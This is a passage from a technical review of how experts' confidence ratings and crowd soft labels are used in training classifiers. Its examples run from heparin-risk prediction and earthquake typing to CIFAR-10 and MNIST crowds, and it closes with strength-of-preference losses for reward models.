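All of these results measure how well a model imitates one expert, so learning the expert's mistakes raises its AUC. The ratings clearly helped models learn an expert's opinion from fewer cases. They would help as much in detecting the illness only if the expert's opinions were accurate, and checking that would require blood test results.

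### Ten cases with ratings against sixty without

Heim and Hauskrecht used data from the same project to test a different kind of model. They had 549 cases from one expert and 571 from another, more than the 377 in the thesis. They also numbered the experts differently. Judging by the average ratings, their expert 1 is probably expert 2 in the thesis, and their expert 2 is probably expert 1.

Their method, CAMEL, learns a measure of distance between patients. It weights and combines 49 measurements so that patients with the same class label are close together and patients with different labels are far apart. The similarity of two patients is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. Similarity is 1 when d is 0 and falls towards 0 as d increases.

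Let S₊ be a patient's average similarity to the other patients labelled "at risk", and S₋ the average similarity to those labelled "not at risk". The model's confidence that the patient is at risk is

S₊ / (S₊ + S₋)

Training increases each patient's margin, m, which is the similarity to the patient's own class minus the similarity to the other class. A penalty on the weights sets many of them to zero, so a doctor can more easily see which measurements the model relies on.

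The version that uses ratings adds a penalty for pairs in the wrong order. If patients a and b have the same class label and b has the higher rating, the penalty is

λ max(0, mₐ − m_b)

where λ sets how much the order counts. Take the two at-risk patients with ratings of 0.65 and 0.95. Suppose the first has an average similarity of 0.5 to at-risk patients and 0.2 to the others, and the second has 0.4 and 0.3. Their margins are 0.3 and 0.1, and the model is 71% confident about the first but only 57% about the second. The order is wrong, so the penalty is 0.2λ. It disappears as soon as the second patient's margin catches up, whereas the ranking loss in the thesis demands a minimum gap.

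This penalty works as intended only if ratings express certainty about the class label, but the experts rated risk. For patients labelled "not at risk", a lower risk rating means more certainty. Heim and Hauskrecht do not mention reversing these patients' ratings, and the averages they report for them, 0.29 and 0.11, are on the original scale. If they did not reverse the ratings, the penalty pushed the model towards the wrong order for 473 of expert 1's 549 patients. Their good results make this unlikely, but anyone who copies the method should reverse the ratings for the "not at risk" class.

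For expert 1, CAMEL needed 60 training cases without ratings to match the AUC it reached with 10 cases and ratings. No other model in the comparison was significantly better, even with 100 cases. Ratings never reduced the AUC for either expert. For expert 2, however, the ranking support vector machine from Nguyen's group did better than CAMEL at 10 and 20 cases. Two methods that fitted the ratings directly did poorly, but again they did not use the class labels.

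The ratings also made the models simpler, raising the share of zero weights from 79% to 90% for expert 1 and from 75% to 88% for expert 2. For expert 2, the two most important measurements were the latest platelet count and whether the patient was on heparin, both of which make medical sense.

The comparison of 10 cases with 60 doesn't count the labelled cases used for tuning. In each of 20 trials, Heim and Hauskrecht set aside 100 cases for training and divided the rest equally between a test set and a validation set. They used the validation set to choose λ and the strength of the other penalty. For expert 1, it had about 225 labelled cases, so the model "trained on 10" needed about 235. Every method with settings to tune used the same validation set, so the comparison between them is reasonable. But a hospital with only 10 labelled cases could not have tuned the model this way.

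The thesis gives better evidence that ratings reduce the number of cases needed, because Nguyen chose his constants by cross-validation within the training cases. Going by his figures, ratings in four categories reduced that number to between a fifth and a half of what it was without ratings. The 0 to 100 scores reduced it less.

Heim and Hauskrecht leave out detailed results for a third expert, whose ratings they call "prohibitively noisy". They report that models using this expert's ratings alone did poorly, and that adding the ratings to class labels did not improve results. Setting the expert aside is a fair way to show what good ratings can do, but it makes the method look more dependable than it would be for a hospital that has not tested its experts. Repeating the random splits 20 or 100 times does not solve this problem, because it measures variation between splits, not between experts.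 Two of the three experts gave useful ratings, but three people are too few to estimate how common useful ratings are.

### Confidence in diagnoses of urinary infection

De Vries and Thierens tested their soft-label methods on diagnoses of urinary tract infection. A diagnosis requires symptoms as well as bacteria in the urine culture, so medical experts read the patients' notes. They labelled 906 cultures from 810 patients as "infection" or "no infection" and gave each label a confidence from 5 to 10. The researchers used the 717 cultures that also had a urinalysis result.

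Dividing an expert's confidence by ten gives a soft label. With a confidence of 8, "infection" becomes an 80% probability of infection and "no infection" becomes a 20% probability. When an expert gave a confidence of 6 or less, a second expert joined the discussion, which continued until they agreed. Every final confidence was at least 6.

The researchers trained the models on 5% to 80% of the cultures and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. With three of the four standard classifiers, the best soft-label ensemble had about the same AUC as the best class-label ensemble. With the fourth, the support vector machine, class labels were slightly better. Soft labels had no clear advantage even with the smallest training sets of about 36 cultures. The researchers suggest that the two classes were easy to separate with very little data.

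In this study, fitting the ratings' values did little or no harm to the AUC, unlike regression on the heparin scores. A likely reason is the design of the rating scale, in which a confidence between 5 and 10 could not contradict the verdict. Every "infection" therefore had a soft label of at least 0.6 and every "no infection" had one of at most 0.4, so a model that fitted these labels also learned the verdicts. The heparin scores came from a separate question, so a model that fitted them could learn an order that disagreed with the verdicts.

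Most of the soft-label models also gave probabilities closer to the experts' stated confidence. De Vries and Thierens measured this with the total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference between the model's probability and the expert's (0.2 if the model gives 0.9 and the expert gave 0.7). They describe the soft-label models as better calibrated to the experts' confidence, which is different from calibration against outcomes. A model trained on the experts' ratings will naturally match them more closely.

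In another test, the researchers drew the test labels at random from the soft labels, so a culture with a soft label of 0.7 counted as an infection 70% of the time. Soft-label ensembles then had the highest AUC with two of the four classifiers. This test treats the experts' ratings as true probabilities, so it cannot show whether they are accurate.

The discussions between experts may have reduced the benefit of soft labels. Ratings add the most information to class labels in uncertain cases, and the experts changed their ratings in those cases. A record can remain just as unclear after two experts agree on a verdict. A team that holds such discussions should therefore save each expert's original rating alongside the agreed one.

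### Shrinking scores by their measured reliability

When several experts score the same cases, an engineer can measure how well they agree and give less weight to scores where they disagree. *Capturing expert uncertainty* does this for small earthquakes at Ruapehu, a volcano in New Zealand. In a 2025 online questionnaire, 89 experts scored 80 earthquakes, divided into eight groups of ten. Each expert scored one group, and each group had 10 to 13 experts.

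The experts considered four types. Volcano-tectonic earthquakes come from breaking rock, long-period earthquakes are usually linked to moving fluid, hybrids have features of both, and "other" covers everything else. For each type, each expert set a slider between −1 (certainly not this type) and +1 (certainly this type).

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which here is 1 when all experts give each earthquake the same score and near 0 when the scores barely depend on which earthquake is being scored. For a single expert, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.58 for volcano-tectonic earthquakes, from 0.29 to 0.63 for long-period ones and from 0.02 to 0.17 for hybrids. Averaging the scores of all the experts in a group raised it above 0.8 for the first two types, but only to between 0.19 and 0.68 for hybrids. More experienced experts did not clearly agree with each other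 more.

To make soft labels, the researchers multiply the average score for each type by the reliability of that average, with negative reliabilities set to 0. If z is the result for one type, its probability is

p = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all four types)

The constant T, called the temperature, controls how decisive the labels are. The researchers set it to 0.3. The table applies the formula to an imaginary earthquake, using the real reliabilities from the sixth group.

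| Type | Average score | Reliability | z | Soft label | Soft label without shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano-tectonic | −0.4 | 0.90 | −0.36 | 7% | 3% |
| Long-period | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 44% | 25% |
| Hybrid | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 34% | 69% |
| Other | −0.6 | 0.27 | −0.16 | 15% | 2% |

The experts' average score is highest for "hybrid", but they agree so little about hybrids that the method ranks "long-period" as the most likely type. The method changes the order of the classes as well as their probabilities. In the real data, no earthquake had a probability above 50% of being a hybrid or "other".

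As a side effect, shrinking raises "other" from 2% to 15%, although the experts thought it unlikely. The formula moves unreliable scores towards 0, the neutral point of the slider, so an unreliable "no" becomes a "maybe". A low intraclass correlation can also occur when experts agree. If they all say "not other" for all ten earthquakes, the scores hardly differ between earthquakes, and the coefficient can be close to 0 despite near-perfect agreement.

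Shrinking each score towards the average for its type would avoid much of this. If the scores for "other" averaged −0.7 over the whole group, the −0.6 would become −0.7 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about −0.67, which is still a clear "no".

The researchers had too few earthquakes to train and test a model, so there is no evidence yet that their soft labels work better than plain averages. They chose the temperature because a value of 1 gave labels that looked too uniform compared with the raw scores.

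Their reliability figures are useful even without the formula. Averaging ratings from four or five experts gave good reliability for volcano-tectonic and long-period earthquakes, and adding more experts helped little after seven or eight. Adding experts did not solve the reliability problem for hybrid earthquakes. Volcanologists define "hybrid" in different ways, and the researchers suggest that some earthquakes may not fit the standard types.

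## Crowd experiments: asking each person for probabilities or pooling many people's labels

In the volcano study, 10 to 13 experts scored each earthquake. Online crowds make larger groups affordable, and researchers have used them to produce soft labels either by asking many people for a class label and using each class's share of the votes, or by asking each person how probable each class is and averaging the answers.

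### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

Suppose 20 people look at a blurred photograph, and each thinks it is 51% likely to show a cat and 49% a dog. If each person can give only one label, all 20 choose "cat" and the pooled soft label is 100% cat, whereas averaging their stated probabilities would give 51%. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) uses a similar example to argue that pooled votes lose information.

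If ten people are certain of "cat" and ten are certain of "dog", averaging their probabilities and counting their votes both give 50%. An averaged probability can therefore reflect disagreement, doubt or both, so an engineer should store each person's answer. Votes reflect doubt only when people's impressions of an unclear case differ enough to split the vote, and the split can be misleading. In the earlier calculation for verdict labels, 75% of the verdicts were "at risk" when the risk was 60%.

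People are often confident even when they disagree with each other. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators judge whether a statement followed from a caption, contradicted it or did neither, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two. The results were almost the same when a photograph replaced the caption.

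*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement as uncertainty about the item itself and low confidence as noise in the measurement. The division is useful but imperfect, because low confidence can also come from the item, as when a photograph is blurred.

The better target depends on the model's purpose. Vote shares suit a model that should predict how people will answer. A model that should estimate the probability that an image shows a cat also needs each person's uncertainty, provided that their stated probabilities are reasonably calibrated. Votes don't use a numerical scale, though, so one person's habit of giving high numbers cannot distort them.

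### Fifty-one votes or six stated probabilities

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 votes on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 set, an average of 51 per photograph. Each of 2,571 online workers sorted 200 photographs into ten classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck", as quickly and accurately as they could.

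The researchers trained eight kinds of image-recognition network on either the vote shares or the original class labels. Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar photographs, such as zebras that the network should call horses. The networks' probabilities improved more than their accuracy did. Cross-entropy against the correct classes fell by 29% on the similar photographs and 38% on the dissimilar ones, largely because the networks were less confident when they were wrong.

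Peterson and colleagues also tested robustness by altering pixels slightly to mislead the networks. After a simple attack, the networks trained on vote shares had roughly half the cross-entropy of those trained on class labels. Their accuracy was higher for five of the eight kinds of network, lower for two and equal for one. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 1% with vote shares and 0% with class labels, but the networks trained on vote shares were less confident in their wrong answers.

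Collins and colleagues wanted similar benefits from fewer people. They recruited 248 people to label 1,000 of the same photographs, mostly ones that had divided the earlier voters, and got about six answers for each. Each person gave:

- the most probable class, with a probability from 0 to 100
- optionally, the second most probable class, with its probability
- any classes that the photograph definitely did not show

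Suppose someone answers "truck, 70" and "automobile, 20" and rules out all six animals. The remaining 10% is split equally between the two classes left, airplane and ship. If someone assigned all 100% to their first two classes but left other classes possible, the researchers reserved a small share for those classes. They then averaged the distributions from everyone who labelled the photograph.

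The form also asked people to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so they may have been partly predicting disagreement rather than reporting their own doubt. That would make their answers more similar to the earlier vote shares.

To compare the labels, Collins and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 7,000 photographs. They changed the labels of only 900 and kept the original class labels for the rest. The table shows results on 3,000 other photographs, measured against the earlier vote shares. Lower is better in every column.

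| Labels for the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original class labels | 2.03 | 0.277 | 15.5 |
| Equal probability for every class | 1.60 | 0.203 | 10.2 |
| Shares of about 51 votes | 1.33 | 0.201 | 8.8 |
| Averages of about 6 stated distributions | 1.37 | 0.203 | 8.9 |

Six stated distributions worked about as well as 51 votes. One reason is that vote shares are coarse with few voters. By the formula given earlier, the standard deviation of a vote share can reach 0.20 with six voters but only 0.07 with 51.

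Six full forms take 192 seconds per photograph, compared with 92 seconds for 51 votes, because the median form took 32 seconds and a vote took about 1.8. When only one person labelled each photograph, stated probabilities did clearly better than single votes, with a loss after an attack of 12.6 compared with 19.2. But a crowd could cast about 18 votes in the time one person needs for the form. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage once time is taken into account. It makes most sense where people are scarce, as with medical specialists.

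Each person also saw two photographs twice, which gives some evidence of how much random noise their answers contain. About 7% of people changed their most probable class. Among the rest, the probability they gave that class changed by 6 percentage points on average. If the errors are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 5 points for a single answer. Juslin and colleagues had estimated 14 points for people's ratings. The 5-point estimate may be lower partly because people remembered their first answers, since the repeats came within a batch of 27.

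An engineer can draw one person's answer at random at each training step instead of averaging the answers beforehand. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) points out that the training target stays the same on average, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. Collins and colleagues got slightly better results with random draws than with averages, both for votes and for stated probabilities.

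### How much of the benefit comes from people's uncertainty

Training on uniform labels for the 900 difficult photographs reduced calibration error as much as human soft labels did, even though uniform labels give every class the same probability and so contain no information about a photograph. It also produced about 60% of the improvement in cross-entropy that vote shares did. Much of the benefit therefore came from not training the networks to be certain about difficult photographs.

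Collins and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the original class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Smoothing needs no extra human work, yet gave lower calibration error than either kind of human label on the 3,000 photographs (0.175, compared with 0.184 for stated probabilities and 0.194 for votes). It also gave a lower loss after an attack. Human labels had better cross-entropy, although the margins of error overlapped. The comparison favours smoothing in one way, because smoothing softened all the training labels, not just 900 of them.

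Peterson and colleagues tested whether uncertainty about individual photographs matters by replacing each photograph's vote shares with the average for its class, so that every cat got the same label. For one network, VGG, cross-entropy against people's votes was 0.54 after training on class labels, 0.42 with these averages and 0.34 with each photograph's own votes, so individual votes helped it predict human disagreement. But on new photographs with ordinary class labels, neither the averages nor the individual votes were consistently better across the eight networks.

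Confidence ratings can also improve the class label itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, trained language models to classify the stance of 3,221 tweets on COVID-19 vaccines and the topic of 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 misinformation. Annotators had rated their confidence in each label. The researchers turned each rating into a probability for the chosen class, then gave the remaining probability to the annotator's second-choice class, if there was one, or spread it over the other classes.

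The table shows the macro-F1 score (higher is better), which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and averages over the classes. Calibration error (lower is better) is in brackets.

| Training labels | Tweets | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2 (0.237) | 67.1 (0.211) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 73.1 (0.198) | 69.0 (0.190) |
| Soft labels from confidence | 73.7 (0.107) | 71.1 (0.096) |
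| Soft labels from confidence and second choices | 74.5 (0.106) | not collected |

For tweets, most of the gain in F1 came from using confidence to choose a hard label, and soft labels added only 0.6. This is surprising because the training tweets had only 1.25 annotations each on average, and weighting the votes can change a label only where people disagree. Wu and colleagues report that scores varied widely between test runs, so the small differences are uncertain. The calibration improvement from soft labels is larger, but for the articles, ordinary label smoothing achieved the same calibration error of 0.096.

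Second choices might still be worth collecting. Wu and colleagues collected them afterwards for tweets with low confidence, from new annotators who may not have shared the first annotators' doubts. Adding these second choices raised F1 by 0.8 when confidence ratings were also used, but lowered it by 0.3 when the ratings were left out.

### Separating soft labels from corrected labels

Collecting many votes can also reveal that the original label was wrong. If a photograph labelled "cat" gets 40 votes for "dog", a network trained on the vote shares learns from a more accurate label as well as a softer one. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, point out that the experiment with 51 votes did not separate these two benefits.

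The researchers recruited 480 people in France, Germany and the United States to label about 5,500 images of single digits. About 3,000 were real handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The rest were artificial blends of two digits, with labels from a neural network. They chose images of varying difficulty and collected about six sets of answers for each. They excluded anyone who got any of three clear test digits wrong.

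For each image, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Pavlovic and colleagues avoided numerical ratings because they consider people poorly calibrated when they give numbers. As one example, they note that people are slightly overconfident on two-choice questions but markedly overconfident when they give a range that should contain an unknown quantity. This is weak support for avoiding numerical ratings, because rating a digit's probability is more like answering a two-choice question. They have a better argument for asking about every digit. Survey research has found that people faced with a list to tick often pick the first plausible option and give the others little thought.

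The researchers trained each network on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on soft labels from the new answers. Comparing the first two measures the benefit of correcting the labels, and comparing the last two measures the benefit of softening them. These effects separate cleanly for the handwriting, but the original labels for the blends were already soft, so switching to majority labels both corrected and hardened them.

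The new majority differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blends. The next table shows how often LeNet, the strongest of three networks, matched the new majority on test images. "Divided" means people's answers did not all point to the same digit.

| Test images | Original labels | Majority labels | Soft labels, "unsure" counts half | Soft labels, "unsure" counts fully |
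|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, unanimous | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Handwriting, divided | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| Blends, unanimous | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| Blends, divided | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% | 65.5% |

Correcting the labels made little difference for handwriting, where few were wrong. Across the three networks, correction changed accuracy by −0.9 to 1.7 points, while softening the labels added 0.9 to 4.9. For blended images on which people agreed, correction added 9 to 15 points and softening another 4 to 7. For blends on which people disagreed, softening generally mattered more, perhaps because such images often have no clearly correct label.

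Some of these gains rest on few images. The test set had 457 handwritten digits, and people disagreed on roughly 180 of them, so LeNet's 2.9-point gain from soft labels on those digits amounts to about five images. When people are unanimous about an image, its soft label is the same as its hard one, so the networks that improved on unanimous images must have learned something from the softer labels on other images.

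Pavlovic and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far a network's probabilities are from the crowd's. If p is the crowd's probability for a digit and q the network's, the divergence is the sum over all digits of

p log(p/q)

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. If the crowd's distribution is 67% "7" and 33% "1", a network that gives 95% and 5% has a divergence of 0.39, and one that gives 70% and 30% has a divergence of about 0.002. The next table shows LeNet's average divergence.

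| Test images | Original labels | Majority labels | Soft labels, "unsure" counts half | Soft labels, "unsure" counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, unanimous | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Handwriting, divided | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Blends, unanimous | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Blends, divided | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

On images that annotators disagreed about, training on soft labels instead of majority labels cut the divergence by about half or more. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives similar examples from three other datasets. Where annotators disagreed, models trained on soft labels reproduced the spread of the annotators' answers, while models trained on hard labels put nearly all the probability on one class.

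Pavlovic and colleagues call low divergence better calibration. As in the study of urinary infections, however, low divergence means agreement with the people who supplied the labels, not with outcomes. The original MNIST labels are close to outcome labels because they record which digit the writer meant. Measured against those labels, LeNet's accuracy on divided handwriting was 72.5% after training on the originals, 69.8% with majority labels and 73.7% to 74.7% with soft labels. Soft labels therefore helped slightly in predicting the digit the writer meant, even though the people who supplied them were only guessing.

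The networks also learned which images people found difficult. For handwriting, the correlation between LeNet's confidence and the share of people who were ever "unsure" about an image was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels. Ordinary label smoothing treats easy and difficult images alike, so it could not teach a network this difference directly. But the study did not test smoothing, so it is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy requires human uncertainty.

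### Turning coarse answers into probabilities

If a form lets people answer "unsure" instead of asking for a number, someone still has to choose a numerical weight for that answer in the training labels. Pavlovic and colleagues tried both the same weight as "yes" and half that weight, then scaled each person's weights to add up to 1.

| One person's answers ("no" to all other digits) | "Unsure" counts fully | "Unsure" counts half |
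|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to 7, "unsure" about 1 | 50% and 50% | 67% and 33% |
| "Unsure" about both 7 and 1 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| "Unsure" about 7 only | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on the new labels never differed by more than two points between the two weightings, and neither was consistently better. This is probably because, as the table shows, they give different labels only when someone combines "yes" and "unsure" for the same image. The table also shows that both can erase doubt. If someone is unsure about 7 and answers "no" to every other digit, scaling produces a label that is completely certain the image is a 7. An engineer could preserve the doubt by giving the unused weight to "not a digit", a class the researchers already used when someone answered "no" to every digit.

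The choice of numbers mattered more for the confidence ratings on text. Wu and colleagues converted the lowest rating to 0.6 and the highest to 1 because this worked best among the conversions they tried. Starting the scale for articles at 0.1 lowered F1 by 0.5 in the main experiment and by 1.2 in a smaller one. An engineer who has some outcome labels could use them to calibrate the levels instead.

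Wu and colleagues also adjusted each annotator's ratings by how often other people agreed with that annotator. This raised F1 from 74.5 to 75.2 for tweets but lowered it from 71.1 to 70.4 for articles. They blame the drop on the ten topics and the small number of articles that several people had labelled.

The formula may also be at fault. Its first step starts from equal probabilities for all classes and treats the rating as new evidence, although a confidence rating should already take everything into account. With C classes, a confidence of c becomes

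c / [c + (1 − c)(C − 1)]

A rating of 0.7 falls to 0.44 with the four classes used for tweets and to 0.21 with the ten used for articles. The adjustment for agreement has to offset this drop, which is harder to do when few people have labelled the same articles.

### Choosing what to ask

None of these studies is a direct trial of numerical answers against coarse ones. Such a trial would randomly assign people to one format or the other, show both groups the same cases, and compare the models trained on their answers using outcome labels. These studies used different images, texts, workers and networks, so their results do not establish which format is best.

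Collins and colleagues came closest by keeping only each person's two most probable classes and weighting them equally, as if the form had asked people just to pick two. When they used the probabilities instead of equal weights, still ignoring the classes people had ruled out, cross-entropy improved only from 1.300 to 1.287, with margins of error of at least 0.06, and calibration error stayed at 0.180. They nevertheless conclude that the probabilities are useful. The people in this test had also thought about probabilities before choosing, and might have picked different classes on a simpler form.

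A stronger argument for coarse answers is that they take less time. Collins and colleagues estimate that picking two classes would take 13 seconds per photograph, compared with 26 seconds when people also give two probabilities. The digit labellers took about 12 seconds per image to answer ten questions, including any time spent on instructions. But asking about every class becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so people would have to be asked only about a list of plausible ones.

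When many people are available, plain votes work well because they are quick and need no scale. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of their photographs accounted for most of the disagreement, so an engineer could collect a few votes on everything and more only where the first voters differ. When only one or two experts are available, votes reveal little, so the form should let each expert express doubt. It could reasonably ask for the most likely class, any others that are possible, and an optional probability for the first. The engineer could then test on a small set of outcome labels whether the probabilities improve the model enough to justify the extra time.

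## Human feedback for language models: scores, preferences and strength of preference

Companies that build language models also have to decide what to ask human raters. There is no outcome label for the quality of a poem or a summary, so people's judgements are usually the only evidence.

A company typically has language models write answers to many prompts, pays people to judge the answers, and trains a reward model to predict the judgements. A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward, instead of the next word. The company can use the reward in place of a human judge, either to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model, through reinforcement learning, to write answers with higher rewards.

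### Two formats and their losses

People can score each answer separately, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, or choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. If s is the score and r the reward, training on scores usually minimises the squared error:

(r − s)²

For a choice, let d be the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The standard loss, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model, is

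−log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

Here σ(d) is the model's probability that a person would make this choice.

Suppose an annotator scores the answers in one pair 4 and 1, and those in another pair 3 and 2. The reward model gives the better answer 3 and the worse one 2 in both pairs. The squared errors total 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so training on scores widens the first gap and leaves the second unchanged. The choice loss depends only on the reward difference d, which is 1 in both pairs, so it is 0.31 for each and would be the same if the rewards were 13 and 12.

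### Three ways to use strength of preference

To recover some of this lost information, many companies also ask annotators how much better the chosen answer is. An annotator might say "much better" for the first pair and "slightly better" for the second. These graded judgements are much like confidence ratings, and an engineer can match their values, use only their order or ignore them.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of adding strength of preference to the choice loss. Meta subtracted a margin from d, NVIDIA multiplied the loss by a weight, and Apple used a soft label. All three require an engineer to pick a number for each level of strength. The table uses numbers from the paper. "Push" is how fast the loss falls as d increases from its current value of 1, so a larger push makes training widen the gap more strongly.

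| Use of strength | Loss | Push if "much better" | Push if "slightly better" | Gap at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | −log σ(d) | 0.27 | 0.27 | None |
| Margin m of 3 or 1 | −log σ(d − m) | 0.88 | 0.50 | None |
| Weight m of 3 or 1 | −m log σ(d) | 0.81 | 0.27 | None |
| Soft label p of 0.95 or 0.75 | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | 0.22 | 0.02 | 2.9 or 1.1 |

Only the soft label gives the model a specific gap between the two answers' scores to match. With a margin or a weight, the strength of preference affects how hard training pushes the scores apart but doesn't set the gap at which it should stop.

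The soft label also treats a weak preference as doubt. A target of 0.75 means a 25% chance that a person would prefer the other answer, but an annotator can be certain that one answer is slightly better, for instance because the other has a spelling mistake. The lowest of Meta's four levels, "negligibly better / unsure", combined slight preference and doubt. An engineer who wants to measure both should ask annotators separately how much better the answer is and how sure they are.

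*Llama 2* (2023) reports that the margin made Meta's reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and that a larger margin helped further. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had removed the margin because the improvements diminished as the amount of data grew.

### How often scores and choices conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both preferences and scores for 500 pairs of answers. Four online workers chose between the answers in each pair or called them equal, and four scored each answer from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the judgements of three workers in each format and checked whether the preferred answer also had the higher score.

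The two formats gave different results for 59% of pairs, which has become the study's best-known finding. Most of these differences were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The formats produced opposite winners for only 14% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

The scores and choices also came from separate groups of 13 workers, so the 59% includes ordinary disagreement between people. When the researchers compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point if only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Agreement between scores and choices was about 63% by the same rule. That second comparison combined three workers on each side, which should have reduced the noise, so the format may still have had some effect, but the 59% figure greatly exaggerates it.

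Agreement was low in both cases. The two formats matched on 41% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each produced ties and winners. Many of the answers were probably close in quality, since they all came from one small model and about 80% scored above the middle of the scale.

The format of the evaluation also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to 553 new prompts. They then compared these answers with those of a stronger model. When people judged by choosing, the score-trained model's picks won 39% of the time and the choice-trained model's 45%, compared with 34% for answers picked at random. When people judged by scoring, the score-trained model's picks gained 5 points over random picks and the choice-trained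 model's about 4. A test that shares its format with only one of the models is therefore not a fair comparison of formats.

### Scores and choices for the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the same annotators, working for NVIDIA, scored two answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely.

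The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. The correlation was much higher than in the study with separate workers, partly because the annotators had just written down their scores and may have wanted to be consistent with them.

The researchers trained reward models on about 6,800 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly, averaged over four kinds of task. For the last column, they took the model trained on scores and then trained it on choices.

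| Training data and loss | Trained on one format | Trained on scores, then choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 | – |
| Choices, strength ignored | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Choices, strength as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Choices, strength as a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses strength of preference well. Each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, so the 0.3-point difference between scores and weighted choices is little evidence that either is better. The 1.2-point gain from weighting is more convincing. Most of it came from the hardest conversations, which compare a good answer with a better one. Weighting raised accuracy on these from 80.3% to 83.5%, close to the 84.2% of the model trained on scores.

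Training on the values of human ratings worked as well here as training on comparisons, unlike in the heparin study. The test did not use the annotators' own verdicts as the correct answers, so it did not favour either format in that way. The helpfulness scores also measured almost the same thing as the preferences, whereas one pharmacist's risk scores had barely matched the verdicts. Several people had also judged each pair.

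Strength of preference made much less difference when the researchers trained a language model directly on the choices, without a reward model. On Arena Hard, a test with difficult user requests, the models scored 52.8 when training ignored strength, 52.6 when it used strength as a margin and 52.9 when it used strength as a weight. Each score had a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

### Learning only the order of strengths

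Someone who doubts that "much better" is worth exactly three times "slightly better" can let the model learn what the levels mean. Afsharrad and colleagues do this with ordinal regression, which places learned boundaries along the scale of reward differences, much like the boundaries between confidence ratings in signal detection theory. Suppose the boundaries for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones on the negative side. If the reward gap is 2, the probability of "much better" is

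1 − σ(3 − 2) = 27%

The probability of "better" is σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2), or 35%, and the probability of "slightly better" is 20%. The remaining 18% covers ties and preferences for the other answer. Training adjusts the rewards and the boundaries together to maximize the probability of the annotators' labels.

They compared this method with the three hand-set losses on three language models, two NVIDIA datasets and two benchmarks. The version with symmetrical boundaries had the best overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations. Among the hand-set losses, the weight was best in five combinations, the margin in four and the soft label in three, so NVIDIA's result in favour of weights does not hold generally.

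The researchers also deliberately corrupted the strength labels. Moving every label by one level barely changed the average RewardBench score, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. Learned boundaries can move to compensate for a consistent shift. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones also did little harm, but performance fell as that share increased.

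They also report that average error size fell by 87% compared with training on bare choices. Some of that drop may come from the whole reward scale shrinking, because rewards have no fixed unit and their method penalises large boundaries. The number of errors, which is easier to interpret, fell from 433 to 282.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, go further and use only the order of strengths, usually within one annotator's work. Suppose an annotator has a clear preference in one pair and a slight preference in another, and the reward gaps are a and b. The method ranks the clear preference first, the slight one second and a fixed gap of 0 last. The probability of this ranking is

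[exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + 1)] × [exp(b) / (exp(b) + 1)]

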